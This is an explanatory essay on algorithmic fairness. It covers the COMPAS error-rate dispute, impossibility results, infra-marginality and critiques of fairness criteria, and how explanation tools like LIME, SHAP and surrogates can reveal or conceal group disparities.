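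Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova's equation reproduces the false positive rates exactly from the other rows, giving 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, about 70 per cent of its flags for Black defendants would have been correct, compared with 59 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe's critics could then have complained that white defendants were flagged on less evidence. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

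The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. The 45 per cent is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged as higher-risk, but ProPublica's reply to Northpointe described it as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. Of the flagged Black defendants, 37 per cent had no new arrest, compared with 41 per cent of the flagged white defendants.

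ProPublica also had arguments that did not rest on the two error rates. COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than were rearrested (59 per cent against 51 per cent) and fewer white defendants than were rearrested (35 per cent against 39 per cent). In a statistical model that controlled for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This last result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, but it covers employment, housing and friends' criminal behaviour, which the model left out. Differences in those answers could account for some of the gap, though whether a court should count them against a defendant is a separate question.

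Some critics thought a score of 5 was too low a cut-off and that only scores of 8 or more should count as a flag. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at that level too. ProPublica found that, with the higher cut-off, COMPAS was three times as likely to give a false high-risk rating to a Black defendant as to a white one.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica applied its two-year limit inconsistently. ProPublica kept defendants who had been scored too late for a full two years of follow-up if they had been rearrested, but dropped the others. This inflated the overall rearrest rate to 45.1 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent after correction. The error rates barely changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The predictive values did change, because they depend on the mix of outcomes. If the error rates stay as ProPublica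 reported them, Chouldechova's equation implies that about 52 per cent of flags were correct, not 61 per cent. The mistake therefore made COMPAS look more reliable than it was but had little effect on ProPublica's main finding.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, ordinary training for accuracy produces scores that are calibrated within groups, even if the developer never thinks about fairness. Good calibration, the kind of test on which Northpointe's supporters relied, can thus be expected from any competent developer and is little evidence of whether anyone tried to make the system fair. As the score approaches the best possible one, it also violates equalized odds and demographic parity more strongly.

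Whether a tool counts as fair also depends on which groups one compares. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. A judge who read the score the same way for both sexes would therefore be too harsh on women. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and the state's supreme court has approved the practice.

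### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel think a fair decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. This usually produces unequal error rates, because those rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. They reject the idea that unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness.

Suppose a lender knows that every applicant has either a 60 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of paying late, and refuses everyone at 60 per cent. One group of 100 people has 50 at each level. Of these, 60 would pay on time, 20 at the higher risk and 40 at the lower. The lender refuses the 20, so its false positive rate is 33 per cent. Another group of 100 has 10 people at the higher risk and 90 at the lower. Of the 76 who would pay on time, the lender refuses 4, or 5 per cent. The lender treats people with the same risk alike, yet the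 first group's false positive rate is more than six times the second's.

Error rates can differ between two groups even if a lender holds both to the same standard, because they include people far from the threshold as well as those close to it. They can also fail to reveal a difference in standards. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Comparing only the people at the margin, those close to the threshold, shows whether the lender applies the same standard to both groups.

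In the Broward County data, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk of at least 25 per cent, so it is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. To equalise false positive rates, it would do best to set thresholds of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The 2018 paper reverses these figures, but its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter rule fits only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25 per cent and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. Since most violent crime involves people who know each other, Black communities would bear much of the resulting harm. On these assumptions, both groups would be better off with a single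 threshold.

Requiring equal error rates can even favour worse predictions. In the same data, a randomly chosen Black defendant who reoffended had a 76 per cent chance of scoring higher than one who did not, compared with 75 per cent for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made Black defendants' scores less precise by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together and giving them the group's average score. The false positive rates became equal when the 76 per cent had fallen to 57 per cent, barely better than chance. This is a problem for Hardt and colleagues' argument that such criteria encourage decision-makers to collect better data.

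All of this assumes that the risk estimates are right. If arrest records overstate offending by Black people, a single threshold treats Black defendants more harshly than white defendants who pose the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by it. They also assume that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, but concede that separate thresholds might be justified if detaining a Black defendant does more social harm. They don't think calibration is enough either, because a bank could satisfy it and still refuse nearly all Black applicants by scoring them on postcode alone.

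### Are the criteria requirements of fairness?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden takes the objection further. He considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that at most one, calibration within groups, is a requirement of fairness. His argument uses an imaginary case in which the predictions are undoubtedly fair.

Each person in a population randomly receives a biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50 per cent. No other method could be expected to do as well, and this one does not depend on which room a person is in. Hedden supposes that the rooms happen to fill up as follows, and that the coins land heads exactly as often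 as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The method fails every criterion on Hedden's list except calibration, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It fails them even though the base rates are equal, because Room B has more coins that are hard to call. Unequal base rates are therefore not the only cause of such failures. Since nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of the criteria the method fails. If he is right, the impossibility theorems do not show that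 unfairness is inevitable, because fairness does not require most of the conditions that cannot hold together.

Hedden is careful about how much this proves. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being in room B does not affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects where people live, how police treat them and what work they find. He accepts that a failed test may still be evidence of unfairness. A reply to Hedden, summarised by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. They agree that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but think they may be for some of the most widely used ones. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, note that ProPublica's article gave no clear argument for why unequal error rates should count as discrimination.

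*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias in itself, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups, as the COMPAS figures for women illustrate. If people are divided into ever smaller groups, down to single individuals, only a perfect prediction is calibrated for all of them.

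Hedden's argument is convincing against the view that fairness, by definition, requires equal error rates. It is less useful to an auditor who finds unequal error rates in a lender's decisions, because she cannot observe each applicant's true risk. She has to find out whether the gap comes from how risk is distributed within each group, from faulty records, or from the lender ignoring useful information about one group.

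### How close is close enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, but few regulators would object to a difference of one percentage point. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, therefore asked how often a system could come close to equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV across two groups at once. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted by computer the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all of them for equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points on each rate. At a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they report that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

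They then looked at 16 prediction tasks in five real data sets, including exam results in Ukraine, loans in Taiwan and employment in New York. For each task, a program searched for a list of people to flag that was 70 per cent correct and nearly equal on all three rates. The results varied:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Lists that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 42% to 50% | Any length |
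| Travel time, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% of people |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, male and female | 11% and 4% | None |

In the last row, a gap of only about six percentage points between the base rates is enough to rule out a solution. Chouldechova's equation depends on the ratio of the odds, and one base rate is two and a half times the other.

These results are encouraging, but they establish less than the title suggests. The program used everyone's actual outcome to draw up its lists, so it showed that a suitable list existed, not that a lender could find one in advance. A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. Suppose the lender in the loan example improved its predictions until it refused only 5 per cent of punctual payers in group A and 1 per cent in group B, while still refusing 60 per cent of late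 payers in both. Its PPVs would be 92 and 94 per cent. Each of the three rates would differ by less than five points between the groups, yet a punctual payer in group A would be five times as likely to be refused as one in group B.

### Changing the decision or its causes

Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, but it would not satisfy everyone. A perfect version of COMPAS would have flagged 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants in ProPublica's data. It would satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, but courts that followed it would still jail Black defendants more often. Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that such a system would appear fair while punishing Black communities for conditions that past and present discrimination created.

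Green argues that the dilemma seems inescapable only because researchers look at a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. He proposes two kinds of reform, the first of which addresses the causes of unequal base rates. For pretrial detention, this could mean better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which studies have linked to lower crime, and an end to criminal penalties that lawmakers introduced to control minorities. The second reduces the harm that follows from a high score. A court could offer high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them, or stop detaining people for minor offences. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and have seen no rise in reoffending.

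Neither reform disproves the theorems. Error rates and predictive values will still conflict as long as base rates differ and a court detains some people, though fewer people will suffer from the result. Changing the causes of crime may also take decades, but a judge has to decide about a defendant today. Green's argument is strongest as a warning about what a fairness test leaves out. A court that is busy choosing between equalized odds and calibration may never ask whether it should jail people for their predicted risk, and adopting a "fair" risk score can then make detention seem more legitimate. Hedden, Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree with Green about much else, but they also accept that the best remedy for an unequal outcome may be to change something other than the algorithm.

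### Which gaps people accept

Researchers have also asked people which differences they consider fair. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey on infra-marginality conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. Participants read about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The 28 questions varied the accuracy of a model trained on each race alone and the amount of training data for each race. In one example, the separate models were 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems on a scale from 1 to 7: one was 88 per cent accurate for both races, one was 83 per cent accurate for both, and one kept the original 88 and 78 per cent.

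Participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system when the separate models were equally accurate or the question gave no accuracy figures for them. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over the system that gave both races the average accuracy was statistically significant, but its lead over the system that raised both to the higher level was less certain. The ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly when the race with more data also had the more accurate model, perhaps because participants suspected that uneven data collection had caused the gap. Participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap when the race with more data had the less accurate model.

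The survey cannot show what the general public thinks. Tong and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, student residences and LinkedIn groups on data science. Of the 380 people who started, 85 remained after the researchers removed incomplete and careless responses, and 52 of those rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. The questions also used accuracy instead of base rates, because Tong and colleagues thought base rates would confuse participants. Oddly, people preferred 88 and 78 per cent to 88 per cent for everyone, even though the equal figures would have helped one race without harming the other. Tong and colleagues suspect that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Even so, the answers suggest that people care about why a gap exists, which none of the group criteria measure.

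### Choosing the criterion and the verdict

The lender in the loan example can truthfully say that it satisfies predictive parity, and a critic can truthfully reply, from the same figures, that it fails equalized odds. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton (2019) analysed the COMPAS dispute as a contest of this kind, and lists choosing which errors to count and which accuracy measure to use among the two sides' strategies.

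*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a fairness criterion by starting from what the decision does to people. If a flag only leads to a second look, the main danger is overlooking someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. If a flag leads to jail, equal false positive rates protect people who would not have offended. If a doctor applies one threshold on a medical score to all patients, the score has to be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel would dispute the advice about jail, but a choice made this way is easier to defend than one based on which test a particular system happens to pass.

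An organisation that has already seen its results can simply report only the criterion on which it does well. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies with a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see, so it reports several measures side by side. It also cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which the result depended on the test data. After they resampled hiring records to give the groups equal base rates, the system appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

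Whoever tests a system can also choose the cut-off, which groups to compare, and whether to measure gaps as differences or ratios. A regulation that only requires a lender to pass a recognised fairness test would therefore constrain it very little. The lender could choose calibration, which ordinary training tends to produce anyway, and advertise the result without changing any of its decisions.

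## What explanation tools reveal about group fairness

A lender that has chosen a convenient fairness test may also publish explanations of its decisions as evidence of fairness. Their value as evidence depends on what explanation tools calculate. Most of these tools examine how a model responds to its inputs, while group-fairness criteria compare decisions and outcomes across many people.

### How the tools work

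LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple formula to a black box's behaviour around one case. To explain a refused loan, it makes many altered copies of the application and runs the lender's model on each one. It then looks for a formula *g*, with only a few inputs, that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here *z* is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. If the formula gives debt a positive weight, more debt raises the predicted risk of applicants like this one. This may not hold for other applicants, because a formula that fits well around one case can fit badly elsewhere.

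Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94 per cent accurate on new posts, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. LIME could reveal a lender's direct use of race or sex in the same way.

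SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among the inputs. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs join one at a time, each gets credit for the change it brings, and SHAP averages the credit over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

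The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input *i*. There are *n* inputs in total and |S| in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction if only the inputs in S are known. Suppose a lender's model uses income and debt, and gives these risks of default for one applicant:

| Known inputs | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Income only | 30% |
| Debt only | 25% |
| Income and debt | 45% |

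With two inputs, there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half. Income gets ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (45 − 25) = 15 points, and debt gets ½ × (25 − 20) + ½ × (45 − 30) = 10 points. Together they add up to the 25-point difference between the average risk and the applicant's risk.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, this is the only formula with three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, missing inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that input at least as large an effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves the choice of v open. An analyst can fill in the unknown inputs with values from everyone in the data, or only from people who share the applicant's known inputs, and the two choices can give different attributions for the same model.

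A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give a common version, which minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The search starts from the application *x* and looks for an altered application *x′* whose score is close to the desired score *y′*. The function *d* measures the size of the change, and λ sets how much reaching the desired score matters. If either $2,000 less debt or $5,000 more income would secure the loan, the choice of *d* determines which one the applicant hears about.

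A rule list, such as Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. The list can be the model itself or an approximation of a black-box model. Anchors, a related method, finds a rule for a single decision. At least a chosen share of the cases that satisfy the rule, say 95 per cent, must receive the same decision.

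| Tool | What a user can learn from it |
|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs raise or lower the score of applications like this one |
| SHAP | How far each input moved this score from the average |
| Counterfactual | What small change would have reversed this decision |
| Rule list | Which combinations of inputs lead to a refusal |

All four can be calculated without knowing what share of each group the lender refuses.

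### Zero attribution and unequal refusal rates

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and refuses everyone who lives in one district. In group A, 800 applicants live there, compared with 200 in group B. The lender therefore refuses 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, yet group membership has an attribution of zero because it is not an input to the model.

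Every tool would describe this model correctly. LIME and SHAP would attribute each refusal to the district, a counterfactual explanation would give an address in another district, and the rule list would contain a single rule. But someone can find the 60-point gap only by knowing each applicant's group and counting the refusals in each group. A reader who knows the area might suspect a problem, but people may not notice proxies.

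Researchers call this redundant encoding, because other inputs repeat the information in the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* calls proxies made up of several inputs complex proxies. They are harder to spot in a list of attributions than a single input such as district, because each input may look harmless.

An analyst might add group membership to the inputs to see whether SHAP gives it any credit. The result depends on how she fills in the unknown inputs. The average refusal rate is 50 per cent, but an applicant from group A who lives in the district is certain to be refused, so SHAP divides 50 percentage points among the inputs. If the analyst draws values from all applicants, all 50 points go to the district. If she draws them only from applicants who share the known inputs, learning that the applicant belongs to group A raises the expected refusal rate from 50 to 80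 per cent. Group membership then gets 15 points and the district 35, even though the model does not use group membership. Neither result measures the gap in refusal rates between the groups.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that a zero attribution to the protected attribute proves demographic parity for linear models whose inputs are statistically independent. The study also gives a counterexample with dependent inputs, in which the protected attribute is the square of another input. If that other input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, a lender that refuses anyone above 1.5 will refuse half of the people whose square is 4 and nobody whose square is 1. The input and its square have zero correlation, so an ordinary check for correlated proxies would miss this disparity.

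The same pattern appears in real data. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a neural network on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. In a sample of 500 people, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, the most important input. But the network predicted high incomes for one racial grouping at 56 per cent of the rate for the other. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suspect that other inputs act as proxies for race, but they did not test this.

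The converse can also happen: a model may rely heavily on group membership and satisfy demographic parity. Suppose another lender sorts its applicants by credit score:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 100 |
| Middle | 300 | 300 |
| High | 300 | 600 |

The model that uses group membership refuses low scorers in group A and both low and middle scorers in group B, so it refuses 40 per cent of each group. For a middle scorer in group B, SHAP attributes 32.5 points of the refusal to group membership and 27.5 to the score, if the analyst fills in unknown inputs using data from everyone. An auditor who looked only at attributions would object to this model and accept the one based on district. If the lender stopped using group membership and refused only low scorers, it would refuse 40 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B.

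### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Some researchers have mistakenly treated a low attribution for the protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues found this and other mistakes in their survey of claims about explanations. In September 2022 they had 1,003 records from database searches. They narrowed these to 122 relevant articles, then followed citations in both directions to reach a total of 175. They marked each article's claims about explanation and fairness, noted the evidence behind them, and grouped the claims into seven types.

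The broadest claim is that explanations help to achieve fairness, which is left undefined. Three claims concern formal criteria: explanations help people report on fairness, trace the sources of unfairness, and reduce it. The other three are that explanations inform people's judgements of fairness, improve their perceptions of it, and help them apply their own ideas of fairness.

Deck and colleagues object that a low attribution for a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for group fairness. Other inputs can redundantly encode the attribute, and a model may have to use it to equalise rates when base rates differ. They also argue that treating a model as fair because it ignores the protected attribute tacitly makes a moral assumption, that group differences in the other inputs come from personal choices and not from injustice. For example, richer applicants can afford to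 prepare for and retake admissions tests. The same test score may then indicate different chances of success at college in different groups, and taking group membership into account could be fairer.

Deck and colleagues object that tracing unfairness requires defining it first, and that the result depends on the definition. Many methods look for two people who differ only in sex but receive different decisions. Deck and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument that this comparison may make no sense, because inputs that analysts treat as effects of sex, such as occupation, are part of what sex means in society. They add that most of this work ignores other kinds of inequality, including explanations that are less accurate for one group and remedies that are harder for one group to carry out.

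Developers trying to reduce unfairness often start by finding a protected attribute with a high attribution, then remove it or limit its influence. But proxies can take its place, and the change can even increase unfairness if an input has a different meaning in each group. Hateful language, for instance, varies with the group it targets, and a detector that accounts for this can be both more accurate and fairer. If developers remove the group-specific patterns, the detector may keep mainly those that work for the majority.

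Deck and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims explanations benefit fairness should name the method, the kind of fairness and the people who gain. They do not conclude that explanations are useless for fairness. Their literature search ended in 2022, so it misses newer methods, but the objection about low attributions is mathematical and applies to the newer methods too.

### Dividing a disparity among the inputs

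If attributions for individual scores don't reveal a group disparity, an analyst can calculate attributions for the disparity itself. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, shows how. Each person has one SHAP value per input feature, and these values add up to the difference between her score and the average score. The gap between two groups' average scores therefore equals the sum, across features, of the gaps in their average SHAP values.

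The calculation is easy for a linear score. If the analyst treats the inputs as independent, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Its share of the group gap is then its weight multiplied by the difference between the group averages. Suppose a lender calculates risk in per cent as 30 + debt − 0.5 × income + 4 × late payments, with debt and income in thousands of dollars:

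| Input | Average in group A | Average in group B | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | +10 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | +1 | +4 |
| Late payments | 1 | 2 | +4 | −4 |
| Average risk | 26% | 16% | | +10 |

Group A's average risk is 10 points higher. Income accounts for all 10 points, while the contributions of debt and late payments cancel out. For the lender that refused everyone in one district, the same method would assign the whole 60-point gap in refusal rates to the district.

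Such a breakdown can reveal problems that the total hides. The SHAP article simulates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. In one simulation, the data understate both women's defaults and their job histories. The two errors push women's scores in opposite directions, so women and men have about the same average score. The breakdown shows both effects, and the missing defaults show up under purchases of a particular brand, which are correlated with sex. Women who have not bought the brand get worse credit scores than they should.

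In another simulation, the data understate women's incomes, and the breakdown correctly attributes the gap to income. But the breakdown would look the same if women really did earn less, as SHAP's article acknowledges. The lender should correct a recording error, whereas a real difference in income raises the harder problem of what fairness requires when base rates differ.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, apply Shapley's formula directly to the demographic parity gap to divide it among the inputs. They multiply each prediction by 1/*p* in one group and by −1/(1 − *p*) in the other, where *p* is the first group's share of the population. The average of these numbers is the gap.

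Researchers tested the method on a neural network that predicted high incomes from census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They then retrained the network with a penalty for relying on sex. Its output no longer depended on sex, and the attribution for sex fell to zero. Yet the original and retrained networks agreed on more than 98 per cent of the test cases, and the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions for marital status and family relationship rose, which shows that the network had switched to proxies for sex.

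Begley and colleagues then corrected the original network so that it predicted high incomes for men and women at similar rates. The corrected version used sex and family relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other inputs. The hypothetical lender likewise needed group membership to equalise its refusal rates.

Begley and colleagues argue that nobody can hide unfairness by manipulating this kind of explanation, because the attributions must add up to the gap. Their argument holds for the total, but an auditor can calculate that from the decisions without any explanation tool. The individual attributions are easier to manipulate. In their experiment, the attribution to sex disappeared while the gap barely changed.

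The shares also depend on how the inputs are related. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) warns that dividing a disparity among inputs ignores possible causal links between them. If low pay leads to debt, the table above still counts the debt separately from the income that caused it. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) considers auditors who have only records of a model's decisions and cannot run it on altered inputs. They can estimate how much each input might contribute to the disparity, but an input the model doesn't use may appear to contribute because it correlates with one the model does use.

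Even with full access, closely correlated inputs can make the results unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of postcode and income in a model where both predict the outcome about equally well. Postcode might rank third in importance in one training run and eighth in the next, even if only the random starting point changes. For such pairs, an audit of a single model is about as reliable as a coin toss. The study recommends training many models and combining their attributions.

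Even a correct breakdown of a gap in acceptance rates by input doesn't show what to change. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) compares two ways an input can widen the gap. Income might raise acceptance for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its influence would narrow the gap by lowering both rates. Marital status might instead help men and harm women. Reducing its influence would raise women's acceptance rate. The two inputs could account for equal shares of the gap, so an analyst must also look at their effect within each group.

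### A test on hate-speech detectors

Explanations are more likely to reveal bias when the input names the group. Hate-speech detectors, which label online comments as toxic or not, often process comments that contain words such as "Muslim" or "female". *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attributions to such words reveal unfair predictions. The study covered race, gender and religion, using two collections of comments, five language models and 16 variants of explanation methods. It excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

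For each comment, researchers recorded how strongly the explanation attributed the model's label to the word naming a group. They then replaced that word with one for another group and measured how much the predicted probability changed. With the best explanation methods, the two measurements tended to rise together. Some of these methods measure the effect of deleting a word, and others calculate how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word's numerical representation.

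Wang and colleagues also compared an explanation method with asking language models directly whether a prediction relied on bias. They used 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, made on comments about race.

| Way of flagging predictions | Number flagged | Average change when flagged | Average change when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by attribution to the group word | 2,000 | 5.02 points | 0.09 points |
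| Judgement by Qwen3-4B | 86 | 0.07 points | 2.59 points |
| Judgement by GPT-OSS-120B | 399 | 4.42 points | 2.35 points |

The explanation method flagged half of the predictions, including almost all of those that depended on the group word. The smaller language model flagged few predictions, and the ones it flagged were less sensitive to the group word than the rest.

Explanations were poor at picking the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by their average attribution to group words on a sample of 200 or 500 comments. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the group words in the sample and measuring the change. Explanations also often take more computation, so Wang and colleagues advise against using them for this purpose.

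In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used explanations during training, penalising models for attributing their predictions to group words. The gap in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments that a model misses) fell substantially for race, gender and religion, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Results on the other fairness measures varied with the method and the type of bias. When models were trained against attention-based explanations, which use a model's internal weights on each word, those explanations became much worse at detecting the remaining bias.

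These results support using explanations to detect violations of individual fairness, but not of group fairness. Changing a word and measuring the effect tests whether a model treats two versions of the same comment alike. When Wang and colleagues tried to predict which models would have small gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups, neither the explanations nor direct measurements on the sample did better than chance. Improving individual fairness can even worsen group fairness. Adding comments with swapped group words to one model's training data cut the average change for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false negative rates rose from 10 to 18 points. Loan decisions are also harder to test this way, because an application may contain no word for the applicant's race that an auditor could swap.

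### Equal outcomes from unequal reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model can pass every outcome test and still be unfair in how it reaches its decisions. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Suppose a loan requires 10 points. One applicant gets 50 for income and loses 20 for debt, leaving 30. The other gets 40 and loses 30, leaving 10. If both had slightly more debt, only the second would be refused.

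*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) makes the related argument that demographic parity can hold even when a model treats groups differently. In experiments on fair processes and fair outcomes, Wang, Huang and colleagues also found models that had one without the other.

Popoola and Sheppard define fair reasoning by comparing explanations:

P(E | X = x, G = A) = P(E | X = x, G = B)

Here E is the explanation a person receives, G is her group, and X contains the inputs relevant to the decision, excluding the protected attribute and its proxies. Among people with the same relevant inputs, each group should receive the same mix of explanations.

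In the district example, the verdict depends on the choice of X. If the district is relevant to repayment, it belongs in X, and the lender passes because neighbours from groups A and B get identical explanations. If the district is only a proxy for group membership, it does not belong in X. The comparison then includes people from every district, and the lender fails because 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B are refused based on their address. The decisions and explanations are the same in both cases, so to choose between the verdicts, an auditor needs to know why people live where they do and whether living there affects repayment.

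Popoola and Sheppard conclude that observation alone cannot settle whether a model's reasoning is fair, because the data show each applicant as a member of only one group. An auditor therefore has to assume a causal model, or assume that the people she compares are alike in every way that matters. They are right about what would have happened to the same person in another group, but their formula compares different people, so an auditor who has settled on X can check whether it holds with enough data. The causal assumptions enter mainly through the choice of X.

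Their survey is less reliable about what other studies found. It says Begley and colleagues examined SHAP and LIME in healthcare and found less accurate explanations for minority patients. Begley and colleagues used census and COMPAS data, did not test LIME, and did not compare explanation quality between groups. The survey also says Anders and colleagues proved that the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations cannot be fixed, but elsewhere it describes their work as a set of specific attacks. Their paper, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), warns against using common explanation methods as proof of fairness, but also proposes changes that make those methods harder to manipulate.

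The argument about unequal reasoning does not depend on these citations. The survey's further claim, that groups with little training data receive less accurate explanations, relies heavily on the study by Begley and colleagues and needs other evidence.

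## How an explanation can match a model and still hide its bias

Researchers often judge an explanation by its fidelity. For a surrogate model, fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same decision as the model it explains. If a lender publishes a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity, the 5 per cent of decisions it fails to reproduce may all concern one group. The surrogate can then look fair even though the lender's model is not.

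### What 95 per cent fidelity allows

Suppose a lender receives 900 applications from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. A surrogate model approves everyone the lender approves, plus 50 minority applicants the lender refuses.

| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | 540 (60%) | 10 (10%) | 550 |
| Surrogate approves | 540 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 600 |
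| Same decision | 900 (100%) | 50 (50%) | 950 (95%) |

The lender's approval rates differ by 50 percentage points, but the surrogate's are equal. For minority applicants, the surrogate matches the lender's decision at most half the time.

A simple bound shows how far a surrogate can misstate such a gap. Let *d* be the disagreement rate, the share of a group on whom the surrogate and the model differ. Each disagreement changes the group's number of approvals by one, so the surrogate's approval rate for that group is wrong by at most *d*. The gap is one group's approval rate minus the other's, and in the worst case the two errors add up:

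|surrogate's gap − model's gap| ≤ d(majority) + d(minority)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0 + 50 points, so the surrogate distorts the gap as much as the bound permits.

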